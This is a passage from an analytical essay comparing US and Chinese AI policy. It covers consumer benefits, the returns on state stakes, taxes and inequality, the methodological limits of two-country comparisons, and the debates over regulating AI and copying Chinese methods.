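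Chinese households face less of this risk. The government sets residential electricity prices below the cost of supply and makes up the difference largely by charging businesses more. When a province gives data centres cheap power, the provincial government, the grid company or other industrial customers pay for it.

### What users gain

Stanford HAI reports an estimate that generative AI gives American consumers $172 billion of benefit a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a team with the same lead author as the payroll study of young workers, surveyed 2,000 people online in early 2026. They asked users how much money they would accept to give up all generative AI tools for a month. This measures consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The average was $125, and an estimated 115 million American adults used the tools:

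115 million × $125 × 12 months = $172.5 billion

The median user asked for only $11.40. The half of users who asked for that amount or less received at most $7.9 billion of the benefit, or less than 5 percent, so the gains to users are very uneven even though most of the tools are free or cheap. The median had risen from $3.40 a year earlier, much faster than the average, which suggests that ordinary users were starting to find AI more useful.

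The total could be too high. People usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. A student might also want $100 to give up a chatbot while her classmates keep theirs, but be happy to do without it if they gave theirs up too. Adding up individual answers would count this pressure to keep up as a benefit.

OpenAI loses money while offering a free service, so its shareholders are paying for part of the benefit its users receive, much as Chinese investors did in the price war. If developers start charging enough to make a profit, some of that benefit will move from users to shareholders.

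Stanford HAI compares the $172 billion in consumer surplus with developers' much lower revenue and concludes that society gains far more than the developers do. That may well be true, but revenue leaves out the trillions that shareholders have gained on paper. People also can't spend consumer surplus, and a worker who loses $4,000 in wages and gains $1,500 worth of useful advice from a chatbot is still worse off.

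There is no comparable estimate for China. Chinese users probably gain a lot from free chatbots and cheap models, but adoption surveys and price lists don't show how much they gain or which households benefit most.

### Where the returns on public stakes go

Public ownership could spread AI profits more widely if the government's share reaches a public budget, where it can be spent on everyone. In China, much of that money never reaches a public budget.

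A guidance fund that sells a successful investment can often put the proceeds into other companies. Under finance ministry rules from 2015, the government's share of the returns goes to the treasury unless the fund's agreement allows reinvestment. Governments may also give up part of their return to attract private partners. Hefei is known for selling its stakes in successful companies and using the money to back new ones. This can bring jobs and tax revenue to a city, but residents don't receive a dividend.

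China's state-owned enterprises pay part of their after-tax profits into a separate state capital budget, and the government moves some of that money into the general budget, which pays for schools and health care. In 2013 the Party set a target of putting 30 percent of state capital returns into public finances by 2020.

If a state-owned telecoms group earns 133 million yuan before tax from AI cloud services, it pays 33 million in corporate income tax at the standard rate of 25 percent and has 100 million left. Rules from 2014 required telecoms groups to pay 20 percent of their after-tax profits, here 20 million, into the state capital budget. If 30 percent of that goes to the general budget, public services gain 6 million yuan from state ownership. They gain more than five times as much from corporate tax, which a private company would also pay.

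The national totals suggest the returns are modest. In 2024, revenue in China's state capital budgets was 678 billion yuan, about 3 percent of general budget revenue. Spending from these budgets was 313 billion yuan, much of it on the state-owned companies themselves. Local governments used part of the remainder to support their ordinary budgets.

Pension funds also get a share. Under a programme that began in 2017, the government transferred 10 percent of its equity in many state-owned companies to social security funds. Transfers from central companies and financial institutions had reached 1.68 trillion yuan by the end of 2020. This is probably the clearest way that public ownership helps Chinese households. But the companies include banks and oil producers, and nobody has separated out the returns from AI.

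Golden shares bring in very little money, since a 1 percent stake earns only 1 percent of any dividend. State ownership may still achieve what officials want, such as a domestic supply of chips, and residents may benefit from that, but this is different from receiving a share of the profits.

The US government's stakes have a similar limitation. By July 2026 its Intel shares were worth about $33 billion more than it paid. That is roughly $250 per American household, or about eight days of payments from Social Security, the public pension programme. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so the government has to sell shares to collect most of the gain, and the price could fall before it does. The proceeds would normally go into the Treasury's general fund, where they could fund health care or weapons, or reduce borrowing.

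### Taxes, transfers and older inequalities

Taxes redistribute AI profits only after companies and investors have used their deductions. The US federal corporate tax rate is 21 percent, but a 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. A company that buys $10 billion of servers can cut its tax bill that year by up to $2.1 billion, although it will have smaller deductions later. American shareholders pay no tax on a gain until they sell, and their heirs can avoid the tax altogether. China generally exempts individuals from tax on gains from shares they buy on mainland exchanges.

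China's personal income tax also raises little, about 1.1 percent of GDP in 2024, compared with about 8 percent for the US federal income tax alone. Chinese transfers favour people who have had formal city jobs. Retired urban employees receive pensions averaging more than 3,000 yuan a month, while the basic scheme that covers most rural residents pays a little over 200. The tax and pension systems would therefore pass little of the gains from an AI boom in Shenzhen on to an elderly farmer in Gansu.

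The World Inequality Database uses the same definitions for both countries and combines household surveys, tax records and national accounts. Its *World Inequality Report 2022* gives these estimates for 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Income is measured before income tax and includes pensions.

| Share of the national total, 2021 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Income of the top tenth | 41.7% | 45.5% |
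| Income of the bottom half | 14.4% | 13.3% |
| Wealth of the top 1 percent | 30.5% | 34.9% |
| Wealth of the bottom half | 6.4% | 1.5% |

China was somewhat more equal than the United States on every measure, but the difference in income inequality was small. The Chinese estimates are less certain because researchers have much less tax data. These wealth figures don't match the Federal Reserve's exactly because the two sources define wealth differently, and one counts adults while the other counts households.

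Most of this inequality developed long before generative AI. The top tenth's share of Chinese income rose from 27 percent in 1978 to 41 percent in 2015, as private business grew, coastal cities pulled ahead of the countryside and families with urban homes became wealthy. In the United States, the top tenth's share rose from about 34 percent in 1980 to 45 percent in 2021. Economists disagree about how much of the American increase was due to weaker unions, tax cuts, trade and earlier technology.

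The same is true of American share ownership. The 40 percent of households just below the top tenth held 21.2 percent of stocks and mutual fund shares in 2002, 12.4 percent in late 2022 and 11.6 percent in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve. More than nine-tenths of that fall came before the AI boom, so AI has made existing owners richer but has had little effect on who owns the shares.

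No official statistics in either country show how the gains from AI are divided among owners, workers, users and the government. Company accounts don't usually separate profit that comes from AI, and tax records don't identify which capital gains came from it. Data are scarcer for China, which has no official counterpart to the Federal Reserve's quarterly data on wealth shares. Researchers can't even tell how much of the rise in Chinese AI companies' value has gone to the richest households.

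## What a comparison of two countries can establish

Suppose a researcher scores each country's AI out of 100 and gives the United States 80 and China 60. The 20-point gap isn't necessarily the effect of state direction, because the US government has also kept advanced chips from China, and nobody knows how far that has set Chinese developers back. If the chip restrictions lowered China's score by somewhere between 0 and 30 points, China would have scored between 60 and 90 without them. If the two countries were alike in every other way, the effect of state direction would then lie anywhere from minus 20 to plus 10 points, so the researcher couldn't tell whether it helps or hurts.

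China's score without the controls is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under a different policy with all else equal. Nobody can observe it, and measuring the scores of 80 and 60 more precisely would not narrow the range of possible values. Narrowing it would require learning more about the effect of the controls, which in reality are only one of many differences between the countries.

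### Differences besides policy

Export controls are also a confounder because they influence both the supposed cause and the outcome. Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow who testified to a House committee in April, thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI by limiting computing power but also led Beijing to make self-sufficiency in chips a priority. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia held 90 percent or more before 2023. The controls therefore probably lowered China's score for models, may eventually raise its score for chips, and increased state direction.

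Other differences favour one country or the other. Output per person is about six times as high in the United States, so American developers have richer customers. American developers also have more capital. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But China has 1.1 billion internet users and generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, according to CSIS. Sheehan argues in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) that capital, researchers and computing power matter far more than policy.

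Statisticians can adjust for such differences when they have many countries, but two are too few to estimate the adjustment. Some of the differences also result partly from policy. State-owned companies built much of China's electricity system, so a researcher who removed the effect of cheap power from the comparison would remove one of the more likely benefits of state direction, while leaving it in would credit planners with advantages that come from China's rivers and coal.

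### State direction under one-party rule

The Chinese government both subsidises AI developers' computing power and checks their chatbots' political answers. If Chinese chatbots turned out worse than American ones, the cause could be badly directed money, censorship or both, and comparing the two countries could not separate their effects.

China's own history helps a little to separate the effects of industrial policy from those of Party rule. Naughton (2021), in *The Rise of China's Industrial Policy, 1978 to 2020*, counts as industrial policy only real interventions that favour particular industries. By that definition, China had none until 2006 and has had it on a massive scale since about 2010, with the Party in power throughout. The economy grew fastest in the earlier period. Naughton doesn't blame the later slowdown on intervention, because China was also running out of underemployed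 farmers to move into better jobs, and officials intervened more partly because growth was slowing. But most of China's rise as a technological power came before these policies, so it is hard to credit them for it.

### Each country affects the other

A comparison works best when one country's policy doesn't affect the other country's results, but DeepSeek trained V3 on American chips. Chinese labs have also trained their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation, and Anthropic has accused several of them of doing so on a large scale. How much this helped is disputed. Chan thinks it can't fully explain their progress, and *China's AI Policies* notes that American companies' own figures show minimal access by developers such as DeepSeek.

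Influence also runs the other way. A growing number of Silicon Valley start-ups build on Chinese open-weight models, and Chinese researchers' share at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reached as much as half in 2022. Meanwhile, American investors help finance the Chinese system through the 286 Chinese companies listed on US exchanges.

Suppose American research and chips account for 15 of China's 60 points, and Chinese models and researchers account for 5 of America's 80. Without these contributions, the United States would have scored 75 and China 45, and the gap would have been 30 points instead of 20.

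### When policy follows the market

The state of an industry can shape policy as well as result from it. *Strategies of Green Industrial Policy* (Allan and Nahm, 2024) argues that two features of an industry influence what governments do. Officials set precise targets when they know which technology they want, and use open-ended support when they don't. They take charge of investment when a whole supply chain has to be built, and leave decisions to companies when capable firms already exist and need to compete abroad.

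China gave carmakers more choice over electric car technology as Chinese firms caught up with foreign ones. From 2009 the government subsidised cars that met detailed technical rules, and buyers later got the subsidy only if the battery came from an approved list of mostly Chinese manufacturers. The government could be this specific because foreign companies had already shown what a good battery was. Once Chinese firms had nearly caught up, nobody knew which cars customers would want. Under a scheme announced in 2017, carmakers had to earn credits equal to 10 percent of their sales in 2019, rising to 18 percent by 2023, but could choose their own models and technology. Tesla, which makes only electric cars, said it earned $1.6 billion from selling spare credits in 2020.

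The United States has used government-led methods when it had a supply chain to build. In 1976 it helped set up the Gas Research Institute, funded by a charge on pipeline gas. At its height, the institute spent about $200 million a year on projects ranging from drilling to household ovens. It also worked with the entrepreneur George Mitchell on the methods that made shale gas profitable.

If the same is true of AI, being behind may lead a country to adopt state direction. In 2023, Chinese officials could point to ChatGPT and ask for something as good, while American officials had nobody ahead of them to copy. A comparison would then find state direction in the country that was behind even if state direction had no effect on progress, just as people in hospital are sicker than people outside even when hospitals don't make them sick.

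Allan and Nahm studied nine cases, all in energy or electric vehicles. They chose the cases to develop a theory, so the cases can't show how often the theory holds. In the one case that didn't fit, the European Union needed to build a hydrogen industry almost from nothing but planned only a passive subsidy, because the European Commission has a small budget and needs agreement from many governments. Political systems therefore still limit what officials can do.

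*China's AI Policies* cites Allan and Nahm for the claim that governments leave more to companies when a few firms dominate the market. Allan and Nahm's own argument is slightly different and concerns uncertainty and supply chains, but the claim about dominance may still be right. From the start of 2025, 15 Chinese organisations and four American ones released an original open-weight model with at least 250 billion parameters, so Chinese officials have more developers to coordinate. However, the count leaves out closed American models, and China's crackdown on its largest technology companies may be one reason the country has so many competing developers.

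### Yardsticks and missing data

A person who has already decided which system works can usually find a measure to support that view. In AI for physical machines, Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, which suggests that China is ahead. But Chan also reports that experts widely regard Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in driverless cars, which suggests that America is. According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025), Jensen Huang said that China was going to win and, later the same day, that it was "nanoseconds behind America".

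The obvious solution is to choose the measure before seeing the results, but official targets are of limited use for this. Naughton points out that planners face no penalty for announcing over-ambitious targets, so missing one doesn't prove much. Meeting one also proves little if officials can decide what counts, as they can with AI Plus.

The data also depend on what governments publish. In Liu and colleagues' data on national AI policies, yearly budgets average about $4.2 billion for the United Kingdom, $2.6 billion for China and $1.7 billion for the United States. Chinese guidance funds alone probably invested several times the Chinese figure. Many American policies had no stated budget, so the researchers used federal reports on AI research spending, which began with the 2020 budget request. Britain's place ahead of both countries probably reflects differences in disclosure more than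 differences in effort. Chinese figures on AI adoption have another problem because the officials who report them may be promoted if the numbers are good.

### Efficiency and waste

The popular conclusions about the two systems each rest on several premises, and the premises about cause are usually the weakest.

Trent argues that China's models nearly match America's at far lower spending because of state direction, and that state direction is therefore more efficient. The claims about models and spending are roughly right, although 5 or 10 to 1 is a better estimate of the spending ratio than 23 to 1. The claim that state direction is the reason fails, because followers can save money by learning from the leader, and a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek. Chan attributes the Chinese labs' work on efficiency largely to necessity. With fewer chips, the labs relied heavily on designs that run only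 part of a model for each word, and they stored the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

Every Chinese AI developer depended on universities and power lines that the state paid for, which is the best argument for crediting state direction with China's progress in AI. Naughton argues that investment in people and infrastructure did more for China's rise than support for chosen industries. But such investment helps all industries, and a country can make it while leaving AI to the market.

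Cheng's version assumes that markets invest too little in AI because much of the benefit goes to others. Good evidence supports this for research in general. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that research returns about 60 percent to society and only 15 percent to the company that pays for it. The assumption looks much weaker for models and data centres, since four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Cheng could reply that private investors may withdraw as quickly as they invested, which is a fair worry after November's fall in AI shares. Even then, research grants or tax credits might fill the gap without officials setting the industry's priorities.

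Guo and Xu argue the opposite, that officials waste so much capital that China can't sustain an industrial revolution. The International Monetary Fund's estimates support their claim about waste across the economy as a whole. Naughton wrote in 2021 that he could find hardly any case studies describing a particular Chinese industrial policy as a conspicuous success, though he thought it was too early to judge. But the inference from waste to failure is weak, because nobody has measured the waste in AI separately and a wasteful system can still produce strong companies, as China's solar industry shows.

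Guo and Xu can reply that a few impressive models prove little, just as Sputnik did not prove that Soviet planning worked. This reply is reasonable, but they would need to say what evidence could change their minds. One possible test is whether, by the mid-2030s, Chinese firms are making steady profits from techniques they developed first.

### Sharing the benefits

Wide access to AI models doesn't establish that incomes are more equal, because a free model can raise one company's profits and put another company's worker out of work. This weakens the argument that China shares AI's benefits more widely because its cheap, open models bring gains to ordinary people instead of a few owners. Chinese models are cheap, and programmers around the world use them, but no data from either country show how AI's gains are divided, and Chinese taxes and pensions do little to pass them on.

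Public policy may even favour richer places at first. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) examines the trials that China has run since 1980 before extending policies nationwide. It reports that in more than 80 percent of them, officials chose places that were more economically developed than the rest. The study covers all kinds of policy, but the AI pilot zones in Beijing and Shenzhen fit the pattern.

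Defenders can point out that a state with large shareholdings could redistribute the gains later, but so could a government that taxes private companies. Their argument was also meant to be about what China already does.

### Regulation and the American lead

Opponents of AI regulation argue that the American lead is small, that rules slow developers down and that losing the lead would be worse than the harms the rules prevent. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on testing powerful models, saying, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". In June he signed a weaker version, which created a voluntary programme for the government to test models 30 days before release, instead of 90.

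There is some evidence that rules slow companies down. When China began requiring approval for public chatbots, some developers waited several months and others gave up on generative AI. Liu and colleagues found that after countries adopted policies based on guidance and regulation, they produced fewer patents, and fewer novel ones, relative to countries without such policies. But most of these policies were European, and the data end in 2019, so the result is a weak guide to American laws on frontier models.

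The premise that modest rules would make the United States lose its lead lacks support. That lead rests on far more computing power and capital than China has. Some opponents of such rules are also wrong about China. In *Nvidia CEO Says China Is “Going to Win” the AI Race*, Wilkins describes Huang as crediting China with looser regulation, but China's rules on AI services are much heavier than America's.

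Opponents of new AI rules can best reply that small burdens add up. Huang warned that the states could produce "50 new regulations", and even a short delay matters when the lead is measured in months. Opponents also argue that new rules would add little. Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, told a House hearing that federal agencies and some state attorneys general already apply consumer protection and discrimination law to AI. Brookings' *The Global AI Race* also says that existing statutes cover many immediate concerns. This argument is persuasive for a biased hiring tool but much less so for a model that can find dangerous software flaws. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, members of the Trump administration began to see a case for some regulation after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Not all opponents of heavy regulation reject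 new laws. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, wants a light-touch law that Trump would sign.

Supporters of regulation argue that China imposed heavier rules than anything Congress is seriously considering, that its developers largely caught up anyway, and that America can therefore adopt modest rules without serious harm. Both premises about China are correct, but the inference from China to America is less secure. Sheehan, who makes this argument, says that regulation did not cause China to catch up, and its developers might have done so sooner without it. If the rules delayed them by two months, they would still have narrowed the gap, and the critics would still be right that rules slow companies down. A delay may also do less harm to a country that is catching up than to one with a narrow lead.

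Supporters of regulation can reply that China is a clear counterexample to the claim that a country can't regulate AI and stay competitive, and that one counterexample is enough to refute it. They don't need to show that regulation imposes no burden. Sheehan adds that the burden depends on how officials write and enforce rules. China issued narrow rules and revised them often, and its regulators learned about the technology through years of meetings with companies.

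The Chinese case rules out the strongest claim against regulation, but Congress can't use it to estimate what a particular law would cost. Publishing a safety plan, as California requires, presumably costs a developer much less than waiting for a regulator's approval.

### Copying Chinese methods

Those who want America to copy China assume that Chinese methods work and that they would work in the United States. There is evidence for some individual methods, such as giving companies access to government data, but little evidence that the whole approach would transfer. Naughton notes that other scholars have found China's experience hard to transfer, mainly because of the Communist Party's dominance. He also asks which Chinese methods people mean, since he credits the country's success mainly to the market reforms and investment that came before its current industrial policy.

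Advocates' best reply is that America can adopt China's tools without its system. Allan and Nahm's cases support this reply, because very different kinds of government have used similar tools, and the Gas Research Institute was as government-led as many Chinese programmes. If so, however, the comparison with China no longer matters much. A proposal for compute vouchers or shared testing sites needs evidence about vouchers or testing sites, wherever that evidence comes from.

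### Designs that could show more

Comparing Chinese provinces would hold the Party, the national plan and export controls roughly constant. A researcher could, for example, compare provinces that subsidised computing power early with those that did so later. But such a study could overstate a policy's effect. Wang and Yang's *Policy Experimentation in China* reports that local politicians made special efforts during trials, including extra spending, that they didn't repeat when the policy went national. If a pilot city raised robot output by 10 percent with extra money, for example, the same policy might raise it by only 3 percent elsewhere. A good provincial study could correct for some of this, but it still wouldn't measure the effect of national direction, which every province shares.

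American states also share a political system and have different AI laws. But a developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so a Californian law on frontier models can change what people use in Texas. State comparisons would work better for local effects, such as what a tax exemption for data centres does to jobs and electricity bills. Congress could also cut the comparison short by overriding the state laws, as the House draft reported by Roll Call would have done. Even if the laws survive, comparing states can't show what a national industrial policy would do.

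Researchers can avoid comparing two political systems by studying a policy change within one country. China's approval rules took effect in August 2023, so a researcher could measure how long developers took to release models before and after. But Chinese developers were rushing to compete with ChatGPT in the same months, and officials had softened the rules partly because developers were behind. Any difference in release times might therefore not be due to the rules alone. This design suits a single rule with quick effects and would miss slow effects, such as those of training more engineers.

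Studies of many countries average out local events better than a comparison of two. In a study of 42 countries, Liu and colleagues found no fall in other patents comparable to the fall in AI patents. When they assigned policy dates to countries at random, only about 3 percent of the trials produced a fall as large as the real one. Funding and infrastructure policies were followed by more novel patents but fewer patents overall, while strategy and oversight policies had little effect. But countries influence one another in these studies too. After a policy, a larger share of patent citations crossed borders, so the countries without policies may have benefited from those with them. The method also estimates an average effect, which may not apply to two countries as large and unusual as China and the United States.

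Unlike the cases in the other designs, South Korea and Taiwan both began industrial policy under authoritarian governments and kept using it after becoming democracies. Taiwan's government supplied almost half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, the year it lifted martial law. Studying such industries before and after the political change could help separate the effects of state direction from those of one-party rule.

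Economists still disagree about whether industrial policy worked in South Korea, despite decades of hindsight and fairly good data. Korean planners were mostly catching up in established industries, where they could set targets by copying Japan. China has concentrated on newer fields with no clear leader and has spent a much larger share of its economy on them. Neither Korea nor Taiwan had to develop its chip industry while the United States was trying to stop it.
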